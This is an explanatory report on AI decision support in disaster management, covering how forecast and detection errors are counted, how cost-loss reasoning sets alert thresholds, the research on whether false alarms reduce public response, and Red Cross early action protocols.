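# Error tolerance, human handover and crisis communication for AI decision support in disaster management

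## What AI does in disaster management and how its errors are counted

Disaster management, which practitioners in the United States call emergency management, is the work of preparing for floods, storms, fires, earthquakes and other hazards, responding when they strike, and helping communities recover. Emergency management offices coordinate the weather services, fire departments, hospitals, utilities and aid groups that share this work. In a crisis, all of these organizations have to decide quickly, using information that is incomplete but still more than they can read. Artificial intelligence (AI) is used in the field mostly as decision support, meaning software that turns measurements, images, calls or text into a forecast, a detection, a label or a draft, which a person then uses.

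All AI software used in disaster management makes mistakes. An agency that relies on it has to decide which mistakes it can accept, when a person should take over a case, and who speaks to the public during an emergency. It first needs to know which decision each system informs and how to count the errors.

### The main uses and who decides

Hazard forecasting is the most developed use. A model uses current observations to forecast the coming hours or days. A forecaster at a weather or flood service compares its forecast with those of other models and decides whether to issue a warning, and local officials order evacuations partly based on that warning. AI weather models learn from records of past weather, while older, physics-based models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, report that AI models predict the tracks of tropical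 cyclones better than physics-based models but "dramatically underestimate intensity". Their correction to one such AI model, which the language model Claude Fable 5 designed and built in a few hours, is competitive with the best operational forecasts of wind speed and central pressure up to seven days ahead. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three leading AI models with the main ensemble (a set of parallel forecasts) of the European weather centre ECMWF. Both of the AI models in operational use had a larger relative advantage over the ensemble near cyclones than globally. It is therefore no longer true in general that AI models fail on extremes. A forecaster still needs to know which quantity a given model gets wrong, since a forecast that gets the landfall right but underestimates the wind could persuade a mayor not to evacuate.

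Vendors tend to advertise lead time. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) gives Google's own figures for maximum lead time: 24 hours for urban flash floods, seven days for river floods and 15 days for cyclones. An agency would want the error rate at each lead time before planning around it.

Detection software looks for hazards that are already happening. It scans video from hilltop cameras for smoke, or river gauge readings for a sudden rise, and flags what it finds. A dispatcher or duty officer checks each alert and decides whether to send a crew. Wildfire gets the most attention here. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the US market by the research institute RAND, found that more single-hazard products serve wildfire than any other hazard.

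After a disaster, image-recognition models map the damage by grading buildings from satellite, aircraft or drone pictures, often in the damage categories of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). CLARKE, which works from drone imagery, is one such system. The incident commander, who directs the response, uses the map to decide where search teams go first. Recovery officials may use the same map weeks later to decide who gets aid, and an error that a search team would correct on arrival can then stay on file uncorrected.

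In emergency call centres, AI can transcribe and translate calls, group reports of the same accident, and suggest a priority for each. The dispatcher decides which caller gets the next free ambulance. Each wrong priority harms one person, so a pattern of errors is hard to notice.

Language models also summarise reports and draft messages. Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a system that filters and categorises disaster, weather and humanitarian reports so that emergency staff can find what they need. The incident commander uses such summaries to make decisions. The alerting authority, the body with the legal power to send official warnings, decides whether to release draft warnings. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, suggests that chatbots could help with emergency alerts, which people write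 badly, provided the public takes the results seriously. Errors in text are hard to count because a summary may be correct in every sentence but leave out a critical fact, such as a closed bridge.

Jensen and colleagues found that warning and evacuation products use AI mostly to detect hazards, model their spread and compose messages. Fixed rules or people still handle most of the later steps, such as delivering the alert and moving residents. Most AI errors therefore reach the public through a person's decision, and the control level, meaning how much a person takes part in that decision, matters as much as the model.

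The research literature is large but offers limited evidence of how AI performs in live disasters. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, reviewed 51 peer-reviewed studies and sorted them into four categories: decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. They conclude that researchers have tested many of the systems only in narrow settings, on particular types of disaster, and they call for more evaluation in real deployments.

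### How far adoption has gone

Far more AI products are available for emergency management than are used in it. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at RAND counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies with potential relevance to the field. About half were built for emergency management or had a documented use in it, and more than 40% were general-purpose software. Just over half served disaster response, while only 12% served preparedness. The researchers relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies themselves, and neither tested the products nor observed who uses them.

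The same report concludes that most state and local offices are still in the earliest stages of adopting AI. Its main evidence is a 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory, in which 58% of state agencies but fewer than a quarter of local offices had any access to AI. Only 11% of offices at either level had it in-house. Offices serving more than 500,000 residents were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. These figures are more than a year old and are probably too low now.

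*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. Greenberg and Anderson wrote it for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, under the AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE) initiative, which also includes RAND's report. Participants listed 40 promising uses of AI. They most often described already using ordinary language models, for research, note-taking, translation and incident planning. Some did so through personal accounts, without official approval. Managers worried that less experienced staff would not catch the models' errors and would base recommendations on them.

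An agency may thus depend on AI without deciding to. Jensen and colleagues note that, for emergency managers, an "AI product" is often a new feature in a program they already own. Daftari (2026) reports in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* that FEMA chose to move its crisis management system to a cloud service from the company Juvare, after estimating that rebuilding parts of the system would cost $16 million to $25 million. Juvare also sells an AI assistant. Nothing in Daftari's report suggests that FEMA uses it, but many offices will acquire an assistant this way, through software they already use. Most of them will have few staff to check it, since more than half of local emergency management agencies have one full-time employee or none, according to Greenberg and Anderson.

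### The four outcomes

A system that issues warnings has four possible outcomes. A correct alert is a warning followed by the event, and a false alarm is a warning followed by no event of the stated severity. A missed event is one that occurs without a warning, and correct silence means no warning and no event. The invented numbers below describe a model that decides whether to issue a flood warning for one town on each of 1,000 days.

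| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 correct alerts | 24 false alarms | 40 |
| No warning | 4 missed events | 956 correct silences | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, the share of real floods that the model warned of, is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no flood followed, is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of all days on which the model correctly gave a warning or correctly gave no warning, is (16 + 956) ÷ 1,000, or 97.2%.

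A model that never warns would be right on the 980 days without a flood and wrong on the other 20, so its accuracy would be 98.0%, higher than that of the town's flood model. When events are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how often a model correctly gives no warning.

Meteorologists learned in the 1880s that overall accuracy is a misleading measure of forecasts of rare events. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, describes the case of Sergeant John Finley, who forecast tornadoes for 18 regions of the United States and claimed to be 96.6% correct. A critic named Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley's 2,803 forecasts contained 28 correct alerts, 72 false alarms and 23 missed tornadoes, a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm ratio of 72%. His alerts were still much better than chance, since 100 random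 alerts would have caught about two tornadoes. Stephenson also calculates that if Finley had tossed a coin before each tornado forecast and dropped about half of them, his accuracy would have risen to 97.4% while his hit rate fell by half.

Domfeh and Dancy cite an earlier review that reported 99% accuracy for wildfire detection. Without knowing how many of the test images contained a fire, nobody can tell from that figure how many fires the software would miss.

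The hit rate can also mislead on its own, because a model that warns every day catches every flood. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, recommends using it together with the false alarm ratio. The site also distinguishes this ratio from the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-event days on which the model warned. In the example, the false alarm rate is 24 ÷ 980, or 2.4%, while the false alarm ratio is 60%, and a vendor could truthfully quote either.

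The false alarm ratio also depends on how common floods are where the model is used. Suppose the same model moves to a drier town with 20 floods in 10,000 days, and still catches 80% of floods and warns on 2.4% of the other days. It will issue 16 correct alerts and about 240 false alarms. The ratio rises from 60% to 94%, even though the model is no worse at distinguishing flood days from other days.

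The error count also depends on how the agency defines an event. If the warning was for a river above five metres within 24 hours, a peak of 4.9 metres makes it a false alarm, and so does a peak of six metres in the 25th hour. Gaps in the observations also affect the count. Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as people reported, and Stephenson thinks the most likely reason was the thin network of observers. If so, some of the false alarms were real tornadoes that nobody recorded. Tests on archived data also leave out misses caused by outages. About 78% of the products in RAND's survey stop working without a continuous internet connection, and a flood that arrives while the system is offline is a missed event.

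### Precision, recall, F1 and calibration

Software developers call the hit rate recall. They call the share of warnings that proved right precision, which equals one minus the false alarm ratio and is 40% in the flood example. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 ÷ 1.20, or 0.53. F1 does not include correct silences, so a long run of quiet days cannot inflate it. Its weakness for disaster work is that it gives false alarms and missed events equal weight. A model with the same 16 correct alerts but 24 missed floods and 4 false alarms would also score 0.53.

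F1 can be averaged in two ways when there are more than two categories. Suppose a storm hits 1,000 buildings, leaving 900 intact, 80 damaged and 20 destroyed. A model labels 880, 50 and 5 of them correctly. It mistakes 20 intact buildings for damaged ones, 30 damaged buildings for intact ones, and 15 destroyed buildings for damaged ones. Micro F1 pools all the buildings and, when each building gets exactly one label, equals accuracy, which is 0.94 here. Macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for each category (0.97 for intact, 0.61 for damaged, 0.40 for destroyed), which is 0.66. The model missed three-quarters of the destroyed buildings, but those errors barely lower the micro score. For an incident commander looking for people under rubble, the macro score is more useful, and recall on destroyed buildings alone is better still.

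Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the agency sets an alert threshold, the probability at which it issues a warning. Each threshold produces a different table of outcomes, because a lower one catches more floods but also causes more false alarms. The threshold reflects the real chance of an event only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often events happen. Of the events given an 80% probability, about 80% should occur. Evaluators check this by grouping past forecasts by stated probability and comparing each group with what happened. If a river flooded on only 10 of the 50 days that the model rated at 40%, its 40% forecasts are too high.

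Calibration is not enough either, because a model that announced a 2% chance of flood every day would be perfectly calibrated for the first town above but would not help it tell dangerous days from safe ones. The opposite fault is often easier to repair. As *Forecast verification* explains, forecasts with biased probabilities may still separate dangerous days from safe ones, and recalibration can then improve them.

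### Errors in predictions and errors in decisions

All of these measures count prediction errors, where the output did not match the event. They do not count decision errors, where a person or an automatic rule acts in a way that the information available at the time and the agency's plan did not support.

Suppose a plan calls for evacuating a riverside district once the chance of flooding reaches 25%. The model gives 30%, the district evacuates, and the river doesn't flood. That evacuation counts as a false alarm, but it was the right decision under the plan. If the model is well calibrated, about seven in ten evacuations at that probability will end the same way. A correct prediction can also be followed by a wrong decision. For example, a camera system correctly flags smoke, but a dispatcher who has already dismissed three alerts caused by fog that morning dismisses this one too, giving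 the fire more time to spread.

Time pressure alone can change how many wrong predictions lead to wrong decisions. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

An agency that records only the final outcome cannot tell these cases apart, and may pay to retrain a model when the problem was night-shift staffing. It needs to log the model's output, when somebody saw it, and what that person then did.

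## Setting an error margin from the costs of false alarms and missed events

An error margin is the rate and kind of mistakes that an agency agrees to accept from a system for a stated use. Reducing missed events usually increases false alarms, so the agency has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed event. That number depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake are.

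### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a hospital can move its basement equipment upstairs before a flood. The move costs $20,000 in staff time and cancelled appointments, and it saves equipment worth $200,000 if the flood comes. Call the cost of acting C, the loss that acting prevents L, and the probability of a flood p.

If the hospital acts, it pays C whether or not the river floods. If it waits, it pays nothing on a dry day and L in a flood, which averages p × L over many such forecasts. Acting is therefore cheaper when C < p × L, or

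p > C/L

For the hospital, C/L is 10%. Over 100 forecasts of a 30% chance of flooding, moving the equipment every time costs $2 million, while leaving it in the basement costs about $6 million, because a flood follows about 30 of those forecasts. Over 100 forecasts of a 5% chance, moving it still costs $2 million, but leaving it costs only about $1 million in ruined equipment.

L covers only the loss that the action prevents. If the staff have time to save only half the equipment, L falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to 20%. The rule minimizes average cost, so a hospital that could not survive a single $200,000 loss should act at a probability below 10%.

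When the forecast is exactly 10%, nine out of ten moves will be unnecessary, and the hospital breaks even if it makes all ten. This policy is hard to defend to a finance director after four unnecessary moves, which is one reason aid agencies that release money based on a forecast set the threshold, called a trigger, in a plan beforehand.

### The share of the loss that a system saves

The cost-loss rule applies to one forecast at a time. To judge a whole system by its record, an agency can use a cost function from Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*. They wrote it for systems that detect an earthquake as it begins and alert people before strong shaking reaches them, but the arithmetic is the same for a flood or a fire. With a warning system, the user pays

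C × correct alerts + L × missed events + C × false alarms

and without one the user pays

L × (correct alerts + missed events)

The saving is the second amount minus the first. The L × missed events terms cancel, which leaves L × correct alerts − C × (correct alerts + false alarms). To get the share of the preventable loss that the system saves, divide this by the cost without a system. Then divide top and bottom by L × correct alerts, and write f for false alarms per correct alert, m for missed events per correct alert, and r for L/C:

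share saved = (1 − (f + 1)/r) ÷ (1 + m)

An agency that already reports the measures from the previous section can use them directly, because the hit rate is 1/(1 + m) and the precision is 1/(1 + f).

A system with no false alarms and no missed events saves only 1 − 1/r of the losses, because the user still pays to act each time. Minson and colleagues give the example of a printing firm whose presses jam in an earthquake, at a cost of $1,000, unless staff shut them down first, at a cost of $200. Here r is 5, so a warning system could save the firm at most 80% of its losses.

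The share is positive only while (f + 1)/r is below 1, that is, while f < r − 1. If f is higher than that, the user would be better off switching the system off. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*), so f is about 3, and acting on the warnings is worthwhile for anyone whose r is above 4. Going to an inside room for half an hour easily meets that condition, but stopping a chemical plant might not.

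A better model can improve both numbers at once. *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) reports that the hit rate of Japanese flood warnings rose from 80% in 2012 to 95% in 2017, while the share of warnings that proved right rose from 17% to 41%. By the formula, the 2012 warnings were worth acting on only for users with an r above 5.9, and the 2017 warnings for anyone with an r above 2.4. But moving a model to a place with fewer events raises f. In the drier town of the previous section, f rises from 1.5 to 15, so the flood model would help only users whose r is above 16.

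The condition f < r − 1 does not include the number of missed events. In this cost function, a missed flood costs the same as it would have with no system, so misses reduce the saving but never turn it into a loss. This holds only if people do not rely on the absence of a warning. Kotani and colleagues describe an experiment by Oikawa and Katada (2016) in which people who had grown used to frequent evacuation advice took its absence as a reason to stay.

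Chatbots can cause the same problem. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) compared language models' answers with real alerts from the US National Weather Service. Without access to the alert data, the model gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 answers about cases with an alert, describing calm conditions or saying there was no immediate threat. Instructing it to disclose that it could not see alerts did not reduce false reassurance (31 of 69, a difference that could be due to chance). A person who stops watching the river because of such an answer is worse off than if they had not asked. An agency that expects the public to rely on a system in this way should therefore set the cost of a missed event above L.

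### Two thresholds and two users

Suppose ten floods occur over several years, and the agency can run the same model at either of two alert thresholds. The low threshold gives 8 correct alerts, 2 missed events and 12 false alarms. The high threshold gives 5 correct alerts, 5 missed events and 1 false alarm. The hospital and a nearby factory both act on every alert, and each would lose $200,000 in a flood. The factory pays $100,000 each time it shuts down, so its r is 2, compared with 10 for the hospital.

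| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per correct alert (f) | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Missed events per correct alert (m) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Hospital's costs ($2.0 million with no system) | $0.8 million | $1.12 million |
| Hospital saves | 60% | 44% |
| Factory's costs ($2.0 million with no system) | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Factory saves | −20% | 20% |

The model, the river and the floods are the same in every column, but the hospital should choose the low threshold and the factory should choose the high one. An error margin a vendor builds into the product, such as "fewer than 20% false alarms", would suit the factory but cost the hospital $320,000.

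Lowering the threshold adds 3 correct alerts and 11 false alarms. A user therefore takes 14 extra actions to prevent 3 more losses, which is worth it only if r is above 14/3, or about 4.7. The cost-loss rule gives the same answer, because 21% of the extra alerts (3 of 14) were correct, and that is above C/L only when r is above 4.7. The condition f < r − 1 is easier to meet because it only compares the system with having no system. A user with an r of 4 would save 30% with the low threshold but 35% with the high one. An agency should therefore compare thresholds with each other as well as with having no system.

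The hospital's managers also do not need to know r exactly. If they can agree only that a flood would cost between six and thirty times as much as a move, the low threshold is still the better of the two. They can then record its error margin for moving basement equipment, which requires an alert before at least 8 in 10 floods and allows no more than 12 false alarms for every 8 correct alerts.

### How often a perfect earthquake warning would be wrong

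Minson and colleagues used their cost function to find the best threshold for earthquake warnings. They considered a hypothetical system, far better than any real one, that has an earthquake's final magnitude and exact location the moment it starts. The system uses a standard equation to calculate the median shaking expected at the user's site, and alerts the user if that median is above a set level. It cannot predict how far the actual shaking will differ from the median, which is typically about a factor of two in either direction. The difference depends on the particular earthquake, the rock the waves cross and the ground under the site.

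They tested this system on a simulated 480,000-year record of more than 40 million Californian earthquakes, for users in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. They also used a simpler set of 10 million earthquakes placed at random across the state. For each earthquake, they drew an actual level of shaking at random from the range around the median and recorded whether the result for the user was a correct alert, a false alarm, a missed event or a correct decision not to alert. They repeated this for four levels of shaking, from 2%g (2% of the acceleration of gravity, felt as light shaking) to 20%g (very strong shaking).

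At 20%g, with the random earthquakes, 63% of the outcomes were missed events, 25% were correct alerts and about 12% were false alarms. These percentages exclude cases where no alert was needed and none was sent. Results were similar across the four cities.

Small earthquakes cause most of the misses. With each one-unit drop in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times as common, but the shaking only falls by about half. Many more earthquakes therefore fall just short of the alert level than exceed it. Only a small fraction of these smaller earthquakes shake the site harder than expected, but those that do still outnumber the large earthquakes that trigger an alert.

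As a remedy, Minson and colleagues propose alerting users when the expected shaking is much weaker than the level that damages them. The table below is for a user who suffers damage at 20%g. The savings are calculated by putting the paper's error rates into the formula, and the miss rate in the bottom row is worked back from the 80% saving reported there.

| User acts when the chance of damaging shaking reaches | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false alarms | Saved, r = 2 | Saved, r = 10 | Saved, r = 100 |
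|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% | 8% | 24% | 28% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% | −49% | 49% | 71% |
| 5% | 16% | 79% | −116% | 44% | 80% |

Users with a high r have a strong case for a low threshold. Dropping to the floor and holding on under a desk takes a few seconds, and a falling bookshelf can cause serious injury. Minson and colleagues add that false alarms might serve as drills, and that alerts for weak shaking are more likely to arrive in time. They put nuclear power plants at the other extreme, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million and earthquake warnings may not be worth acting on.

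They overstate the case for a low threshold when they expect even users who are only slightly tolerant of false alarms to do best with one well below the damage level, because otherwise most damaging earthquakes will be missed events. A user with an r of 2 should act at a probability of 50%, which puts the threshold at the damage level itself, and a user with a lower r should wait for a higher probability. Such users will miss most damaging earthquakes, but acting on weaker evidence would cost them more than the damage it prevents.

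The cost function also assigns the same loss to every missed event. Many of the misses in the simulation come from small earthquakes, so an agency that expects far worse losses from a great earthquake should calculate the two separately.

Data from real earthquakes support the main recommendation. Saunders, Minson and Baltay (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, tested alert thresholds against shaking maps of 143 earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. If the alert threshold equals the shaking level that matters to the user, the alerted area is too small even when the system estimates the earthquake correctly. A lower threshold reduces misses. Their best thresholds are still high enough that most people who get an unnecessary alert will probably feel some shaking and so understand why they were alerted.

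### Costs that fall on different people

Both formulas assume that the same user pays C and avoids L. In public warnings, one group often pays while another avoids the loss. Suppose closing a town centre costs 100 shopkeepers on higher ground $1,000 each in lost trade, and gives ten riverside households time to prevent $50,000 each in losses. In total, C is $100,000 and L is $500,000, so the town should close the centre when the chance of a flood exceeds 20%. The shopkeepers would never want to close, while the households, who pay nothing, would want the centre closed even at a 1% chance.

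*Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, in the magazine *Nautilus*, describes a dam warning siren that gave eight false alarms in about four years in Carnation, a town of just over 2,000 people in Washington State. The City of Seattle owns the dam and gets drinking water from it. Carnation gets none of the water, but a dam failure could send a 30-foot wave through the town. During the first false alarm, in July 2020, the siren sounded for more than 40 minutes while residents sat in traffic believing that they might drown. Almost all the harm from the false alarms fell on residents rather than the dam's operator.

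The rule still holds, but the agency has to count everyone's costs, not only its own. Where it can, it should give each group its own threshold, for example by alerting the riverside street at 5% and closing the centre at 20%. Where everyone has to get the same warning, the agency can use the combined figures and compensate those harmed by false alarms, though whether to compensate them is a political decision.

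Too many alerts from one agency can weaken other agencies' warnings. US authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to mobile phones in the system's first decade, under differing local policies. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, told *Nautilus* that people who get too many missing-person alerts may turn alerts off and then miss one for a deadly tornado. The agency that issues the missing-person alerts has no reason to include that harm in its own C.

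### Deaths set against money

Any threshold implies a value for L, although many officials will object that no sum of money can stand for a death. An agency that orders a $1 million evacuation at a 5% chance of flooding is treating the loss it hopes to prevent as worth at least $20 million. If it declines to evacuate at 4%, it is treating the same loss as worth at most $25 million. Leaving the value out of the plan makes it harder to notice when two districts are using very different ones.

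An agency that still does not want to put a price on lives has two other options. Minson and colleagues note that their formula needs only the ratio r, which an agency can treat as a measure of its tolerance for false alarms. The duty officers and the mayor can discuss how many unnecessary evacuations they would order to avoid missing one flood, without mentioning money. If they say nine, their threshold is 10%. Alternatively, the agency can set a minimum hit rate for deadly events and choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. In the two-threshold example, a minimum of 80% rules out the high threshold.

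Acting can also put lives at risk, so deaths may belong in C as well as in L. During the Maui wildfires, officials decided not to sound the island's sirens, partly because they feared people would respond by going to the hills, where they would be in greater danger. *Nautilus* reports that many residents never received the phone alerts officials sent instead. When C and L are both measured in lives, the agency can compare them directly, though its estimates of both may be poor.

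The estimate of L is uncertain even when only property is at stake, because it depends on what people do after a warning. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* cites an analysis of the European Flood Awareness System which found that each euro invested returned between 4 and 409 euros. Most of the uncertainty came from the losses avoided, which vary with how people respond. An agency should therefore calculate the threshold for a high and a low value of L, and refine the estimate only if the two thresholds lead to different decisions.

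### Probabilities that are wrong

The cost-loss rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. The model in the previous section gave a 40% chance of flooding on 50 days, but the river flooded on only 10 of them. Suppose a user with a C of $30,000 and an L of $100,000 relies on that model. The user's threshold is 30%, so the user acts on all 50 days and spends $1.5 million to prevent $1 million of damage. The true probability was 20%, which is below the threshold, so the user should not have acted.

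The agency can recalibrate the model, or it can ignore the stated probabilities and choose the threshold from the record. The share-saved formula needs only counts of correct alerts, missed events and false alarms. So if events occur only 20% of the time when the model states 40%, the error does no harm as long as the agency has tested the results of acting at a stated 40%.

This method is weak when counts are small, as they usually are because disasters are rare. In the two-threshold example, suppose one of the ten floods had gone differently at each setting, so that the low threshold caught 7 and the high one 6. The hospital would then save 51% with the low threshold and 53% with the high one, so it would choose the high one instead. Ten floods are too few to rule this out. Minson and colleagues simulated hundreds of thousands of years of earthquakes because even large databases of real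 shaking were too small for their purpose. Most agencies will have to combine local records with those of similar rivers or towns, and should treat a small difference between two thresholds as no difference.

### Whether false alarms reduce later public response

The most serious objection is that the two kinds of error are not independent. Both formulas assume that people respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first. If people learn from false alarms to ignore warnings (the cry-wolf effect), a low threshold gradually makes correct alerts less useful. Researchers have studied this effect for decades and still disagree about it.

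The best-known evidence for the effect is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter found effects of about the same size for warning lead time. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in return for a higher hit rate, or the reverse. If they are right, the case for low thresholds for earthquakes does not apply to tornadoes.

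The study measured casualties, not behavior, so it does not show whether anyone ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events about how they had responded. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, and less likely to have sheltered. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with estimated odds of taking protective action that were about 18% lower. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, and only 11% of the households in the sample had responded to the survey.

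Almost two-thirds of the people interviewed thought false alarms were very rare in their area, although in most of the counties more than half of all tornado warnings were false. After controlling for other factors, the actual share of false warnings had no significant effect on how common people thought false alarms were, and this perception had no significant effect on whether they acted. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, because if false alarms discouraged people from acting, it was not because people knew how common they were. The share of false warnings may instead be a proxy for some other difference between the counties.

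Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016 and found no such effect. The false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking action during a past tornado. On average, people guessed that 39% of warnings were false alarms, and those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to report having acted. Respondents said they mostly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58% said that it made them more likely to listen to future warnings. These answers come from an online survey and may not match what people actually do. The actual false alarm ratio in the respondents' counties averaged about 87%, so the study provides little evidence about how people would respond in a place with few false alarms.

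An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,000 people in the United Kingdom played ten rounds of a game for money. In each round, players saw a forecast and stated how many of their 500 points they would pay for protection against an extreme season. For the first nine rounds, one group had accurate forecasts, one had too many false alarms and one had too many missed events. All three had accurate forecasts in the tenth. Players who received a warning in that round offered an average of 330 points after accurate forecasts and 305 after many false alarms. This cry-wolf effect was small, and the probability stated in the forecast influenced offers more than the players' history did.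 Players who had experienced many missed events offered more than the others, with or without a warning.

Research since 2025 has come mainly from Japan and is just as divided. Kotani and colleagues studied 127 municipalities in the 2018 floods and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where flood warnings had a higher false alarm ratio, but no such pattern for missed events. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had ratios for only four prefectures and gave every municipality its prefecture's figure. Any other difference between the four prefectures could therefore explain the result. The ratios also came from the 2018 floods, so they had to assume that earlier warnings had performed the same way.

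Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, surveyed 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture after a tropical storm in 2023. Those who thought false alarms were common were not significantly less likely to protect themselves. But when Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 997 people in Kyushu for *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who had felt pleased or relieved when a flood did not come. Like the American studies, the Kyushu study found no link between the real false alarm ratio and people's beliefs about it.

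On this evidence, false alarms probably do reduce later response somewhat, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. An agency can still work out how large the effect would have to be to change its decision. If only some people respond to an alert, and the rest lose what they would have lost without it, the share saved falls in proportion to the response. In the two-threshold example, users like the hospital save 60% with the low threshold and 44% with the high one, so the low threshold remains better unless its false alarms reduce the response by more than about 27%. In the British experiment, the average offer fell by 8% when the false alarm ratio rose from about 25% to 58%, a somewhat smaller change than the one between the two thresholds (17% to 60%). People playing for a few pounds are a poor guide to people deciding whether to leave home at night, but 8% is far below 27%. For a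 user whose r is only just above 4.7, a much smaller drop in response would favour the high threshold.

Forecasters have acted on the worry about false alarms anyway. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the Alabama meteorologist James Spann had "no doubt" that a high false alarm ratio killed people in 2011. Lim and colleagues note that the false alarm ratio for US tornado warnings fell after 2012, as did the hit rate and lead time. By Simmons and Sutter's estimates, that trade would not change the number of deaths much.

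An agency can also try to limit the damage that each false alarm does. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about them, which can reduce scepticism about later warnings. Watanabe and colleagues suggest presenting them as a chance to practise evacuating. Giving the public the probability with the warning may also help, since players in the British experiment kept responding to the probability after many false alarms. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* simulates flood warnings, with public trust rising and falling according to the system's recent record, to look for the threshold that best balances false alarms and missed events. An agency could do the same, but it would have to guess how quickly trust falls and recovers.

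The mayor of Carnation told *Nautilus* of driving up to the evacuation site each time the town's siren sounded and finding that "nobody's coming up". A low alert threshold produces more false alarms but also more correct alerts. Carnation's first false alarm had no such benefit, because it came from a crew working on the equipment rather than from a forecast. The alert that ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, sent in December 2025 for an earthquake that had not happened also lacked that benefit. An agency should count such faults separately from forecasts that did not come true and set an error margin close to zero for them, since it can eliminate them without missing more events.

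## Writing the margin into a plan before the disaster

An agency can work out a sensible threshold and still fail to act when a forecast crosses it. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2011 famine in southern Somalia, which followed 11 months of early warnings. The international appeal for Somalia was only 47% funded during several months of urgent warnings, but more than 100% funded within two months of the declaration of famine. Donors were uneasy about paying for a disaster that might not happen, and aid agencies disagreed over what to do. Nobody had a duty to act on a warning, and officials who did act could expect to be blamed if they were wrong.

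As a remedy, they proposed settling the forecast, the action, the money and the responsible person before the season starts. Red Cross and Red Crescent societies now do this in many countries and usually call it anticipatory action. Their plans are a useful model for any agency setting an error margin, because the planners must consider how often they are willing to spend money on a disaster that does not come. They call this acting in vain. The share of actions taken in vain is a false alarm ratio, counted per action instead of per warning.

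### The parts of an Early Action Protocol

An Early Action Protocol is a national society's plan for one hazard. It specifies a trigger, the actions that follow, and the money the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) will release for them from its emergency fund.

The Philippine Red Cross has an early action protocol for typhoons. According to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2026), the trigger is a bulletin from the national weather bureau, PAGASA, 72 hours before expected landfall that forecasts winds of 185 km/h in Luzon or the Eastern Visayas, or 118 km/h in two southern regions. The main action is to fit strengthening kits to the houses most at risk. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol 2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the five-year budget at CHF 535,290. About CHF 319,000 of that pays for training and for storing kits in advance, and the rest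 is for use when the trigger is reached.

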